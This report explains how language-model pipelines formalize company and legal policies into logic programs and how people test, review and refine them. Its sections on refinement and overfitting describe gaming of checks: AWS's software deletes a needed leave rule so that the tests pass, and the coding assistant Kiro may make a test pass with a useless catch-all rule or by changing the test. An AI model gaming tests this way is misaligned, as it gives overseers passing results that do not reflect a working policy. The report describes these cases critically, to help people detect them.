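Terms can be too coarse as well. Horner and colleagues told the models to write `complaint(X), urgent(X)` instead of `urgentComplaint(X)`. With the combined term, a rule about all complaints would not apply to urgent ones unless another rule linked `urgentComplaint` to `complaint`.

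### Building and merging a vocabulary

One way to avoid duplicates is to settle the terms before the model writes any rules. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* explains how customers can define variables first and then import the document. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes an access-control pipeline that looks up the glossary entries most similar to each sentence and adds them to the prompt. For example, the prompt defines "HCP" as "Health Care Personnel" before the model classifies the term by type. In Wang and colleagues' pipeline for confidentiality agreements, the model aligns equivalent expressions in the contract and the question before translating either into logic.

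Another way is to show the model the terms it has already used. *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning* (2026) does this with the names and descriptions of existing concepts from the same policy. But when Horner and colleagues listed all the earlier names, the models more often reused them where they didn't belong, so the researchers suggest listing only the most relevant ones.

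They also tried giving the models all the passages at once:

| Model | Terms: one passage at a time | Terms: all at once | Expert rules matched: one at a time | Expert rules matched: all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 96 | 64 | 30 of 52 | 36 of 52 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84 | 58 | 31 of 52 | 23 of 52 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 64 | 32 of 52 | 29 of 52 |

All three models used fewer terms, but two matched fewer of the experts' rules. Horner and colleagues noticed that the models often combined several facts into one rule when the text required separate ones. Newer models should handle long inputs better.

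For long documents, Amazon's service instead formalizes each passage separately and merges the vocabularies afterwards. As An and colleagues describe, software converts each variable into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It then compares the embeddings by cosine similarity:

```
similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
```

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and |a| and |b| are the lists' lengths as vectors. A result near 1 usually means that the two texts have similar meanings. The software groups similar variables into clusters, replaces each cluster with a single variable and updates the rules. If two variables share a name but fall into different clusters, it renames them, which could keep a notice "period" apart from a pay "period".

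Similar descriptions can have different meanings. "Months employed" and "months employed, excluding unpaid leave" would probably have a similarity score close to 1, but they give Dora different values.

Some systems therefore add conditions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) merges policy concepts from different documents, such as "Pension Age Increase" and "Statutory Retirement Age Reform", only if the lawmaker takes the same position on both, both affect the same groups of people, and their similarity is above 0.4. The knowledge-graph system links concepts from different policies using a threshold of 0.70, but it keeps both concepts, so a wrong match is easier to undo. In one version of the system in *SCOPE and SCION* (2026), software first forms the clusters. The model may then name only what is in them and must cite evidence from the text.

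In Amazon's pipeline, experts review the vocabulary only after the merge, and the review is optional. Someone who sees only the merged variable may not realise that it used to be two. It would be better to show reviewers both original descriptions, each next to its source sentence, and ask them whether the same person could have different values for the two variables. Dora could, so her company should reject the merge. If the owner can't think of such a person and past records don't contain one, the merge is probably safe. Reviewers can skip this check for differences in spelling, but they need it for any merge that would change a decision.

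### Competency questions as acceptance tests

A competency question is a question that an ontology must be able to answer. *Towards an Ontology for the Foundations of Software Languages* (Lämmel, 2026) summarises the standard process, in which people write these questions at the start, when they decide the ontology's purpose and users. They then look for existing vocabularies to reuse, design the concepts with experts and encode them. Lämmel's own ontology, for example, must be able to answer which concepts Java shares with OCL, a language for writing constraints on software models.

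For the leave policy, a personnel manager might write these:

| Competency question | What the vocabulary needs |
|---|---|
| How many months of Dora's employment were unpaid? | Unpaid leave, separate from employment |
| Did Ana work here before her career break? | Start and end dates for each period of employment |
| Who works between 35 and 40 hours a week? | Weekly hours, not just full-time status |

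To use the questions as acceptance tests, someone turns each into a query and runs it on sample data with known answers. If they can't write a query because the vocabulary lacks a term, the company finds the gap before anyone writes a rule.

Passing these tests doesn't show that the rules are right. A vocabulary could be sufficient to answer all three questions while the leave rule still tested for `> 12`. Duplicate variables could also go undetected if the sample data used only one of them, so a search for duplicates is still needed alongside the competency questions.

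*Towards Automated Ontology Generation from Unstructured Text* (Talukder, Mridul and Seneviratne, April 2026) used competency questions both as requirements and as tests. A language model read two synthetic life insurance contracts page by page and wrote questions with expected answers. One clause, for example, entitles a beneficiary to $50,000 when the policyholder dies. To answer a question about that payment, the ontology has to connect the payment to the beneficiary, the death, the amount and the currency.

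The researchers compared two ways of building the ontology. In the direct method, one agent wrote it from the text and the questions. In the other, four agents divided the work. A Domain Expert listed the concepts and constraints, and a Manager planned which existing concepts to reuse and which to add. A Coder then wrote the ontology, and a Quality Assurer checked it against the plan and ran software checks.

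| Measure | Equivita contract: direct | Equivita contract: four agents | Sentinel contract: direct | Sentinel contract: four agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall design (1–5) | 1.33 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| Avoiding redundancy (1–5) | 1.00 | 2.40 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| Average score on questions, formal queries | 63% | 62% | 40% | 44% |
| Average score on questions, model reading retrieved parts | 60% | 71% | 45% | 55% |

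Planning improved the design scores considerably but made little difference to the formal queries, which are closer to what a solver needs. The gains were larger when a model answered from retrieved parts of the ontology, probably because this method tolerates mismatched names. Talukder and colleagues think the formal scores are too low because the model that judged the answers sometimes rejected correct ones. For instance, it might reject a policy's identifier when the expected answer was "the Policy".

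Redundancy remained a problem because an agent has to compare each new concept with the whole ontology, not just the current page. Talukder and colleagues suggest keeping a separate register of existing concepts, which would also help a human reviewer.

The evidence is thin because each method ran only once per contract, using a mid-sized model, and five language models scored the designs without expert review. A model also wrote the questions and the expected answers. If it misread a clause, the ontology and its test could contain the same mistake, so someone who knows the contracts should write or approve the questions.

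### The comparison between a model and its annotators

People also disagree about how concepts relate. Itoku, Theil and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models*, report that a model reached an F1 score of 0.97 on such a task, compared with 0.68 for human annotators. F1 combines precision P, the share of a labeller's positive answers that are correct, with recall R, the share of true positives that the labeller finds:

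```
F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)
```

The task was to decide whether one concept is essential to another. Verbal communication is essential to mentoring, for example, but written communication isn't. Four annotators first labelled 973 pairs separately, and all four agreed on only 22% of them.

They then met to discuss the other 759 pairs. In these meetings they replaced a scale from "critical" to "irrelevant" with one based on frequency, and counted a concept as required only if it was "always" necessary. The work took about 50 hours, and the labels they agreed on became the reference answers.

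The human score of 0.68 measures how closely the annotators' first labels matched the ones they agreed on after discussing the cases and settling the definition. The model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.76 with a one-sentence instruction, 0.85 when guidelines from the sessions were added, and 0.97 after seeing 200 worked examples with the agreed labels. The annotators never labelled new pairs separately under the agreed definition, so the study can't show whether they or the model would apply it better.

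The score of 0.97 also looks better than the detailed results. Itoku and colleagues published these counts for 324 test pairs:

| | Reference: required | Reference: not required |
|---|---|---|
| Model: required | 53 | 9 |
| Model: not required | 7 | 255 |

The F1 score calculated from the counts is 0.97 for "not required" but only 0.87 for "required". The model's answers matched 95% of the reference labels, while a program that always answered "not required" would have matched 81%.

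The choice of definition could have mattered more than any of the model's errors. The model rated 72 of the pairs "usually necessary", which counts as not required. If the company had decided that "usually" was enough, all 72 answers would have changed. People had to make that decision before the model could apply it.

The original annotators then re-examined the 16 disagreements after reading the model's reasoning. They sided with the model every time, taking about one minute per pair instead of four. Some of the reference labels may well have been wrong, but seeing the model's argument before deciding can cause automation bias. The annotators also didn't recheck the 308 pairs on which the model and the reference agreed, where both could be wrong. In a better test, new experts would judge a mixture of pairs without knowing which answer came from the model.

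The study supports having people agree on a definition and a set of examples, then having a model apply them to many more pairs, but it doesn't support letting the model choose the definition.

### Gaps, distant exceptions and vague terms

Some vocabulary problems come from the policy itself. AWS contrasts a clear rule that requires "at least 12 months of continuous service" with a vague one: "Eligible employees may apply for parental leave subject to manager approval." The vague rule doesn't define "eligible" or explain when a manager should approve.

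The vagueness may be deliberate, though. Another of AWS's examples is "Refunds are handled on a case-by-case basis." If a model rewrites this as a 30-day limit, it removes discretion that the company may have wanted to give its staff. Only the policy's owner can decide whether to replace that discretion with a rule. If the owner keeps the discretion, the program can treat a manager's approval as a fact that a person enters.

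Gaps need the same kind of decision. If the handbook doesn't mention employment before a career break, either counting it or ignoring it creates a new policy. AWS offers a prompt to help find such questions before formalization. With this prompt, a model labels each rule as explicit, implicit or a common-sense limit, such as a ban on negative ages, and lists the ambiguities separately. The implicit rules and ambiguities are good topics to discuss with the owner.

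Exceptions are easier to miss when they are far from the rule they change, because each section makes sense alone. An and colleagues use a fictional park where admission costs $37.50 in the low season. One section gives seniors a 40% discount and adds a $10 fee. The next section lets visitors pay up to half the price with credits, which they can buy cheaply. It also limits the discount to 25% for anyone who pays with credits. With 10% tax, a senior who uses 15 credits pays about $35.34. A program that missed the limit would calculate $29.15, even though every rule in it would match a sentence in the policy.

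Splitting a document makes this kind of error more likely. AWS's service accepts at most 50,000 characters at a time, and AWS recommends dividing a large handbook by subject. Before dividing the handbook, someone should list its cross-references and write test cases that need rules from both sides of each split.

Models can mishandle even short cross-references between clauses. Under the telecommunications code that Horner and colleagues studied, a supplier may close a complaint only if the consumer consents or the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. The models created terms for compliance with those clauses but didn't use them when formalizing the clauses themselves. As a result, no rule could establish compliance, and a supplier could never close a complaint on that basis. Giving the models all the passages together didn't solve the problem.

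A shared vocabulary doesn't settle every question of interpretation. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders agreed on common terms and then separately encoded the same copyright provisions. About 85% of their terms matched in meaning, but only 26 to 53% of their rules did. Horner and colleagues also point out that only a court can give the authentic interpretation of a law, and only for provisions that come before it in a dispute. A company has more freedom with its own handbook because the owner can rewrite an unclear sentence. Where a statute sets the rule, the owner can only choose a reading and record it as provisional.

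### Owners, versions and rechecks

Each policy section and each shared term needs an owner. Suppose payroll wants `tenureMonths` to include unpaid leave to simplify its reports. The change could also give Dora full pay during parental leave. The term's owner should know which rules use it and consult the people responsible for those rules before approving a new description.

The checks needed after a change depend on what has changed:

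| Change | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| A sentence in the handbook | The linked rules and terms, and any rules that depend on them |
| A variable's description | Translations of ordinary questions, including ones that used to work |
| A merge or split of variables | Every rule that used the old variables, and any stored facts |
| A new document | Duplicate terms, conflicts and exceptions to existing rules |
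| The owner's interpretation of a term | Test cases and past decisions that relied on the old interpretation |

Changes to descriptions are easy to underestimate because they leave the rules untouched. A test that sets `tenureMonths = 12` directly will give the same result as before, since it skips the translation from ordinary language. The company also has to test questions worded that way, such as whether someone who joined a year ago qualifies.

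Links between the program and its source reduce rechecking. *PolicyKG* (2026) describes a pipeline that divided 81 pages of a university's policies into 1,663 sentences and recorded where each came from in the original files. If the rules are also linked to these sentences, anyone who changes a sentence can find the affected rules without rereading all 81 pages. However, the links have to stay current. In AWS's service, a user who edits a policy has to regenerate the fidelity report, which otherwise still describes the old policy.

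The company should also keep old versions. Suppose it reduces the leave requirement from 12 months to 6 on 1 January, and an employee appeals a December refusal in February. The reviewer needs the December rules, descriptions and handbook text to judge whether the refusal was right at the time. AWS keeps a working draft separate from numbered versions, so a company can record the version number with each decision.

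Adding a document can also erase existing rules by accident. When a user imports one through AWS's API, the request must include the complete current policy, or the new content will replace that policy instead of adding to it.

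## Setting objectives and refining the task instructions

Even with a clear handbook and a sound vocabulary, a company has to decide how cautious the program should be. It should do this before a language model writes any rules, because the choice affects both the program and when a case goes to a person. When decisions turn out wrong, the company has to work out whether to correct the program, its source material or the instructions given to the model.

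### Which wrong decision is worse

Suppose the company puts the loss from wrongly refusing parental leave at $12,000 and the loss from wrongly granting it at $4,000. A person can settle a case correctly for $100. If q is the chance that an applicant is entitled to leave, the expected losses are:

```
refuse automatically:  q × $12,000
grant automatically:   (1 − q) × $4,000
ask a person:          $100
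```

Automatic refusal is cheaper than asking a person only if q is below 0.83%, and automatic approval only if q is above 97.5%. Requests with q between these values should go to a person. The company can therefore accept up to a 2.5% chance of error when it grants leave automatically, but only a third of that when it refuses automatically.

A solver doesn't supply q, so the company must estimate it from past audits. If 1 in 200 automatic refusals were wrong, the expected loss is $60 per refusal, and the company can keep refusing automatically. If 1 in 50 were wrong, the expected loss is $240, and a person should check every refusal. The company should do this arithmetic in ordinary code, because Kudum and colleagues found that mentioning the losses in a prompt changed the models' estimates.

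AWS's confidence threshold also controls how cautious the system is, but it is based on how many models agree on a translation, not on how likely they are to be right. An and colleagues showed that raising it removes correct approvals along with wrong ones.

### What happens when the rules are silent

A program can contain separate rules for granting and refusing leave:

```
eligible(X)   :- full_time(X), tenure_months(X, M), M >= 12.
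ineligible(X) :- full_time(X), tenure_months(X, M), M < 12.
```

The company then chooses one of three defaults for applicants whom neither rule covers:

```
refuse(X) :- applied(X), \+ eligible(X).                     % refuse
grant(X)  :- applied(X), \+ ineligible(X).                   % grant
refer(X)  :- applied(X), \+ eligible(X), \+ ineligible(X).   % ask a person
```

| Applicant | Default: refuse | Default: grant | Default: ask a person |
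|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, full time, 18 months | Granted | Granted | Granted |
| Eli, full time, 8 months | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Carla, part time, 30 months | Refused | Granted | Person decides |
| A contractor | Refused | Granted | Person decides |

Carla is entitled to leave and the contractor isn't, so either automatic default gets one of them wrong.

Asking a person also catches some boundary errors. If the model writes `M > 12` in the first rule and `M < 12` in the second, neither rule covers Ben's 12 months, and his case goes to a person. If it writes `M >= 12` and `M =< 12`, both rules cover him. Prolog derives both conclusions without a warning, so the program needs another rule that refers such conflicts to a person. But if the model writes `M > 12` and `M =< 12`, the two mistakes leave neither a gap nor an overlap, and the program refuses Ben.

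Refusing by default makes more sense for AI agents that can change files or send data, because an agent can usually repeat a blocked request once someone approves it, but a deleted file may be impossible to recover. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes a service that blocks every tool and network destination unless a team has allowed it. Before a team accepts a change to the rules, Greenlight shows which scenarios and recorded requests the change would block, so the team can see how much work a stricter rule would interrupt.

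In AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, the application sets the default, not the solver. When a claim is SATISFIABLE, AWS suggests that the application add the missing conditions to the reply, ask the user about them, or send the reply with a caveat.

The application also needs a default action for text that the model could not translate. In an AWS example, a student claims the right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for fake notes, the result can be VALID, with the words about the fake note listed separately as an untranslated premise. An application that reads only the result would accept the claim. A cautious company would send such cases to a person.

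### Which tests define success

In AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy*, a question-and-answer test consists of a reply, the expected result and, optionally, the question. A reply can contain several claims and gets the worst result among them, so two VALID claims and one IMPOSSIBLE claim make the reply IMPOSSIBLE.

The expected result can depend on what the company wants from its chatbot. If the chatbot replies that full-time employees can take parental leave but doesn't mention the 12 months, the result is SATISFIABLE. The company might accept this reply to a general question but not to an applicant, so it would write different tests for the two situations.

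AWS's service can also generate scenarios for a person to approve or reject, starting with those most likely to be wrong. These scenarios test only the rules, not the translation from ordinary language. But approving a scenario in which Ben gets leave would not expose the faulty rule. The service saves an approved scenario as a test that the combination is possible, and the faulty rule passes that test because `> 12` leaves Ben's case undecided. The manager would have to reject the scenario in which Ben does *not* get leave and explain that 12 months are enough. A question-and-answer test that expects VALID for Ben would also expose the fault.

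### Where a correction belongs

Suppose Ben writes that he has worked full time for a year, the chatbot replies that he is eligible, and a test of this exchange fails. The same failure can have several causes:

| What someone finds | Where to correct it | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The test expects INVALID, although the handbook entitles Ben to leave | Test | Change the expected result to VALID |
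| Ben wrote "about a year", so the model had to guess | Case translation | Ask Ben when he started |
| The model recorded "a year" as 1 | Vocabulary | Add the conversion to the description of `tenureMonths` |
| The model recorded 12, but the rule tests for `> 12` | Rule | Change it to `>= 12` |
| One chapter of the handbook has "12+ months" and another "more than 12 months" | Source policy | Have the policy's owner choose |
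| The model has misread "+" in other limits too | Task instructions | Explain the notation, and correct the existing rules |

A correction in the wrong place can make the test pass but cause errors elsewhere. For example, instead of correcting `> 12`, someone could change the description of `tenureMonths` so that the model rounds partial months up. Ben completed his twelfth month yesterday, so he would be credited with 13 months and get his leave. But an employee with 23 months and a day would be credited with 24, and would qualify for a sabbatical almost a month early.

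### AWS's diagnostic order

In its troubleshooting guide, AWS advises users to check the translation of the case before the rules. The solver is sound, so an unexpected result must come from a bad translation or a bad rule. AWS considers a bad translation the more common cause and describes fixing variable descriptions as "faster and less risky than changing rules". The rounding example is an exception, because every rule that uses a variable depends on that variable's description.

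Some results are reasons to check the translation itself. If the models disagreed, the user compares their translations to see whether they use different variables or values. If the result is IMPOSSIBLE, the user first looks for contradictory facts, such as an employee who is both full time and part time, and then for conflicting rules.

For the other results, the user checks that the translation has the right variables and values. If it does, the next step depends on how the result differs from the expected one:

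| Expected | Actual | What to examine | Causes that AWS lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| INVALID | VALID | The rules that prove the claim | A missing rule or variable, or a rule that allows too much |
| VALID | INVALID | The rules that contradict the claim | A rule that is too strict or that the model misread |
| VALID | SATISFIABLE | One scenario where the claim is true and one where it is false | An incomplete reply, or unnecessary rules |

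With only the `> 12` rule, Ben's test falls in the last row, but neither cause fits, because the reply mentions everything relevant and the policy has no unnecessary rule. One remedy in AWS's guide, changing the expected result to SATISFIABLE, would hide the error. The two scenarios are more helpful. Ben works full time and has 12 months in both, and only his eligibility differs. Since the reply leaves out no relevant condition, the rules must fail to cover his case.

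Once users know the cause, they can correct the policy with annotations that add, update or delete a variable, a rule or a custom type. They can also avoid the notation by writing a new rule in ordinary English, or by commenting on a rule or scenario and letting the software work out the change, but they still need to be exact.

### The refinement workflows of June 2026

On 23 June 2026, AWS announced two workflows that automate much of this work. One of them, iterative refinement, corrects rules. It needs at least one saved test and one to five source documents, and AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyIterativeRefinementContent* also allows up to 4,000 characters of written feedback. The software drafts a change, simulates its effect on the saved tests and adjusts the change if they still fail. The user sees only the final proposal.

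The other workflow corrects ambiguous variables and needs neither tests nor documents. The software runs trial translations with the policy's variables, finds the variables that cause disagreement, and proposes clearing up their descriptions or merging them. Any merger needs the check for lost distinctions described earlier. The workflow can also deal with confusing names. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* gives the example `timelyReportingNotFeasible`. To record that timely reporting is feasible, a model has to negate a name that already contains "not", and models often drop one of the two negatives.

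AWS demonstrates iterative refinement with a policy that approves leave for a part-time employee with 8 months of service. The policy grants leave to anyone with at least 6 months of service, and no rule excludes part-time staff. The user asks for a rule that excludes them. The software adds one but also deletes the rule that grants leave after 6 months. The failing test now passes, the other three tests still pass, and the user accepts the changes.

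Unless another rule grants leave to full-time employees, the policy can no longer confirm that anyone is eligible. The software had a reason to change the old rule, because keeping it beside the new one would have created a contradiction for part-time employees with 6 months or more. A better repair would have limited the old rule to other employees:

```
(=> (and (>= monthsOfContinuousService 6)
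         (not (= employmentStatus PART_TIME)))
    isEligibleForParentalLeave)
```

AWS advises users to trust the test results over the list of changes. In this example the list was more informative, since it showed the deleted rule while all four tests passed.

If a proposal fails, AWS recommends discarding it and trying again with more specific feedback and a shorter source document. After two or three unsuccessful rounds, someone should edit the rule by hand.

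### Which changes need a person's acceptance

AWS tells customers that no refinement takes effect until they approve it. This is true in the console, the service's web interface, but the API works differently:

| Change | What puts it into effect |
|---|---|
| Annotation or refinement in the console | A user selects "Accept changes" |
| Refinement through the API | A separate call saves the proposed policy |
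| Change suggested by Kiro, AWS's coding assistant | The user confirms it and can first inspect it in the console |
| New expected result for a test | Someone saves the edited test |

A script can make the API call that saves a proposal, so a company could automate the whole process without anyone reading the changes. The company could prevent this by allowing only the policy's owner to make that call.

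Accepted changes go into the working draft. If a company applies the draft to live conversations, an accepted change affects employees immediately. If it applies a numbered version, the change takes effect only after someone creates and selects a new version, which gives another chance to check the policy.

A second person should also approve edits to tests, because someone could make a failing test pass by changing its expected result. AWS's review screen covers only changes to rules, variables and types.

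### Overfitting to tests

A program is overfitted to its tests when it passes them but does not follow the policy in other cases. For example, the crudest correction for Ben would be to add the fact `eligible(ben)`, which would not change the result for anyone else with 12 months of service.

AWS warns that Kiro may overfit when it suggests rule changes. In AWS's example, a test of a homework policy returns SATISFIABLE when the user wants VALID, and Kiro may suggest a rule that makes every submission unacceptable. The test would then pass, but the policy would be useless. AWS advises users to give Kiro more guidance. Kiro may also conclude that the policy is right and the test should change.

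The usual protection is to hold some cases back until the correction is finished. Since AWS's software simulates each change on the saved tests, the held-out cases must not be among them. They should include cases near every corrected limit, such as full-time employees with 11, 12 and 13 months, and cases from rules that the correction should not affect. If the source document grants leave after 6 months, a case with a full-time employee at 8 months would have revealed the problem in AWS's leave example.

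Held-out cases become less reliable with repeated use. If a useless correction has a 5% chance of passing them by luck, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts passes is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). Once someone has used a held-out failure to guide a correction, that case belongs with the ordinary tests, and the company needs a new held-out case to replace it.

AWS also recommends comparing fidelity reports before and after a refinement, because a change that makes tests pass can also make a rule less faithful to the source document. AWS treats a lower accuracy score as the warning sign. Users should compare coverage scores too, because deleting a rule is more likely to lower coverage by leaving a sentence of the document without a rule.

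### Revising the instructions step by step

To keep the model from repeating a mistake in the next handbook, the company has to revise the task instructions, which can affect every rule the model writes.

Revising the instructions starts with collecting translation failures. The record of each failure includes the source sentence, the generated rule, the corrected rule and a case where the two rules give different results. The collection also needs sentences that the model translated correctly, because a new instruction could cause the model to mistranslate them.

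Next, someone looks for a common cause among the corrected errors. Suppose reviewers have corrected five rules. Four had the wrong meaning for a "+" after a number, and the fifth left out unpaid leave. The omission is a separate problem and should wait for its own revision, because if the company changed two instructions at once and the results improved, it would not know which change had helped.

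The first attempt might be "Treat numerical limits as inclusive." The company then has the model translate the old and new sentences again:

| Handbook text | Correct condition | Before | "Limits are inclusive" | Revised instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave after "12+ months" | `M >= 12` | `M > 12` (wrong) | `M >= 12` | `M >= 12` |
| Approval for expenses "over $200" | `A > 200` | `A > 200` | `A >= 200` (wrong) | `A > 200` |
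| Probation for "under 6 months" of service | `M < 6` | `M < 6` | `M =< 6` (wrong) | `M < 6` |
| A bonus "after 5 years" | Owner has to decide | `Y > 5` | `Y >= 5` | Flagged as unclear |

The instruction corrects Ben's rule but breaks two others. An expense claim of exactly $200 now needs approval, and an employee with exactly 6 months is back on probation. A test set with only the leave rule would have shown only an improvement.

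The company therefore rolls back the instruction and tries a narrower one: "'12+', 'at least 12' and '12 or more' include 12. 'Over 12' and 'more than 12' exclude it, and so does 'under 12'. If the wording is unclear, flag it and do not choose." This version corrects the leave rule without changing the other two. It also sends the bonus rule to the policy's owner, which the original instructions did not.

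Models vary between runs, so one successful translation could be luck. The company should run the old and new instructions several times on the same sentences and count how many rules the new one corrects and how many it breaks. If it corrects 12 and breaks 2, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.013 in an exact test). The two broken rules still need attention, because one could be the rule that cancels health insurance.

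If the company accepts the new version of the instruction, it should record the version number with every program generated from it. Rolling back the instruction later will not repair those programs, so someone will have to find them and correct or regenerate them.

### SCOPE

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) automates a similar loop. Its system turns a written policy into Python code that sends narrow questions to a small language model and combines the answers. This code is not a logic program, but the system has to solve the same problem of correcting one case without spoiling others.

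Refinement starts with a small set of cases that people have labelled. After each run, a stronger model examines the failures and traces back through the recorded answers to find which ones would have to change for the result to be correct. It compares each failure with similar cases that the program decided correctly, to check that a correction would not break them. Every revision must be based on a clause, definition or exception in the policy, not just on a phrase in one case. If the results stop improving, the system returns to the best earlier program and tries something substantially different.

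The system also generates new cases where the program probably departs from the policy. A "teacher" model labels each case without seeing the intended answer, and the case counts only if the teacher's label matches that answer. This resembles asking for another draft that disagrees with the others, but here the disagreement is between the program and the policy text.

Mazza and Levi tested the system on four tasks with GPT-5.4 nano answering the narrow questions. They compared it with two automatic prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, which rewrite a prompt and keep the versions that score well:

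| Task | Policy in the prompt | Better of the two optimisers | SCOPE without generated cases | Full SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check an automated critic's verdicts | 60% | 69% | 78% | 84% |
| Decide whether an agent escalated a complaint correctly | 56% | 61% | 82% | 82% |
| Check an agent's research plans | 59% | 66% | 81% | 87% |
| Identify the dashboard tiles a user means (overlap score) | 38% | 56% | 74% | 78% |

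Generated cases helped significantly on three tasks. But Mazza and Levi did not test the system without its comparison to correctly decided cases, so it is unclear how much that comparison contributed.

The optimisers revised the prompt of a model that judged each case directly, so their scores don't show how well they would improve instructions for writing logic. But a better prompt can be enough for a stronger model. On the first task, SCOPE with Gemini 3.5 Flash ended up with a single question, and rewording it raised accuracy from 87% to 93%.

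Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the failures, revised the programs, generated the new cases and acted as the teacher. If it misread "12+", the generated cases could reinforce the mistake. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that the program's correctness depends on the teacher's reading of the policy. If a clause is unclear, the policy's owner would have to provide the label.

People can also write reusable instructions themselves. In *Toward Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues use "Meta-Rules", in which experts record lessons about formalization that would otherwise be lost with each prompt. Their system writes formal contracts for system components and code, not logic programs. On one benchmark, it produced fully verified code in 25 minutes, while the baselines had not succeeded after 33 minutes. One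 benchmark is weak evidence, but an expert who reviews each lesson can at least reject any that fits only the example it came from.

### Approved instructions that did not help

*Admitted Is Not Effective* (Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2026) tested a loop with versioned instructions and a separate approving role. The experiment used ordinary Python code, and AI agents running on the same mid-sized model filled every role, including the approver's.

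The agents planned, wrote, reviewed and corrected changes to two software projects. After every ten changes, one agent read the review comments and proposed edits to the instructions. Another agent, called the Notary, accepted or rejected the proposals and recorded its reasons. Each proposal had to cite at least two pieces of evidence, one of them a review comment. The Notary accepted 55 of 89 proposals. It rejected 8 because they cited comments that did not exist, 25 because the evidence was too weak and 1 because of a contradiction.

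The researchers then compared the original and final instructions on 120 new problems, with two runs per problem for each version. The agents succeeded in 62 of 240 runs with the original instructions and 56 with the final ones. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), but it gives no sign of an improvement. Review comments fell from 114 to 100, which was also within ordinary variation.

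One likely reason is that the loop received little feedback. The reviewing agent made only 0.45 comments per change, although the researchers had planned for about six. In addition, the Notary checked whether a proposal had evidence behind it but not whether the new instruction worked. A manager who approves instructions because they sound sensible would make the same mistake.

The agents may also have ignored some of the instructions. When the researchers planted an instruction to add a comment to each changed file, the agents followed it in 65% of files, but they followed a similar instruction about each changed function in only 16% of functions. The researchers could not measure compliance with most of the learned instructions, because 65% of them were to "verify" something, which leaves no trace in the code. For the leave policy, "check every limit against the handbook" has the same weakness.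 "Quote the handbook's wording beside every limit" is better because software can check that the quotation is there and a reviewer can compare it with the rule.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues recommend treating each instruction as a hypothesis. Its author would state the expected effect, and the approver would accept the instruction only after repeated runs showed that effect. This can take many runs, and they estimate that detecting a shift of 0.2 comments per change would take about 225 pairs. Testing an instruction about "12+" should take far fewer, because the company can choose sentences that contain a "+" and a solver can compare each result with the corrected rule.

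### Removing old instructions

None of the 55 accepted edits deleted an instruction. The Notary approved 46 additions, 5 merges and 4 replacements, and the instructions grew from 1,070 tokens to between 1,528 and 1,801. The system limited each stage to 3,000 tokens, but the longest section reached only 820, so nothing had to be cut to stay under the limit. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues suggest a limit of about 400 tokens per stage, close to the original size. They also cite a study in which instruction files for coding agents gained an average of 4.9 instructions per saved edit, and another in which such files raised costs by more than 20% without generally improving results.

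As instructions accumulate, they can contradict each other. Suppose the model translated "more than 5 years" as `>= 5`, and someone added the instruction "Use strict limits for length of service." A year later, someone else adds that "12+" includes 12. Both instructions apply to the parental-leave rule, and the model may follow either one on a given run.

To avoid this, whoever adds an instruction should first look for an older one to replace. The record for each instruction should include the failure that prompted it, the cases it should change and the cases it must leave alone. The company can then remove one instruction at a time, regenerate those cases several times and delete the instruction permanently if the results don't change without it. It makes sense to do this when the model changes, because a newer model may no longer make the mistake an old instruction was meant to prevent.

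## How much human review improves correctness

Very few studies have measured how many more decisions a generated program gets right after people work on it. Several others describe the errors that experts found, but not how many they missed.

### Amazon's airline-refund policy

The most direct comparison is a case study by An and colleagues, who had Amazon's service formalize Ryanair's refund policy and compared the result with a version that people had revised over several hours. The 62 tests came from sentences in the policy, questions and answers written by a language model, and others written by three people. In 44 of the tests, the service should have approved the answer.

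| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 11 of 44 | 20 of 44 |
| Other answers wrongly approved | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Soundness | 96.8% | 100% |
| Recall | 25.0% | 45.5% |

The gain in soundness is two fewer wrong approvals in 62 decisions, and only 18 of the tests could have produced a wrong approval. By the formula for random audits, finding no wrong approvals in 18 tests is compatible with a true error rate of up to 15%. The published rate of wrong approvals before review is 8.7%, but the counts give 11.1%.

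The rise in recall is better evidence that the review helped. The service approved nine more correct answers after the review than before. That increase would be hard to explain by chance unless the service also stopped approving five or more correct answers it had previously approved, and that number can't be determined from the published totals. The service still failed to approve 24 of the 44 correct answers.

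Some of the improvement may be overfitting, because the reviewers ran some of the tests while revising the policy. They held back only about a third of the tests (roughly 20), and the published results combine these with the rest.

Software found some of the faults, and people decided how to correct them. Ryanair's policy first refuses refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but a later passage allows refunds for passengers who were denied boarding. The service had formalized both statements without linking them. When tested on a passenger who was denied boarding, the service returned IMPOSSIBLE and listed the two conflicting rules. The reviewers could then see that the general rule lacked an exception.

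Other problems had no clear answer in the text. The policy offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this includes passengers who waited and then flew. Only Ryanair can settle that. The revised version would pass the tests if the people who labelled them chose the same reading as the reviewers, even if Ryanair meant something else.

### Errors that experts found in privacy rules

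In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. One AI agent wrote a short scenario with a yes-or-no question, a set of rules for answering it and the facts of the case. Four other agents scored the scenario, the form of the rules, the logic and the legal accuracy from 0 to 100. A draft went to human reviewers once its average score passed 70. This filter is weak because a draft with three perfect scores and a zero for legal accuracy would pass with 75.

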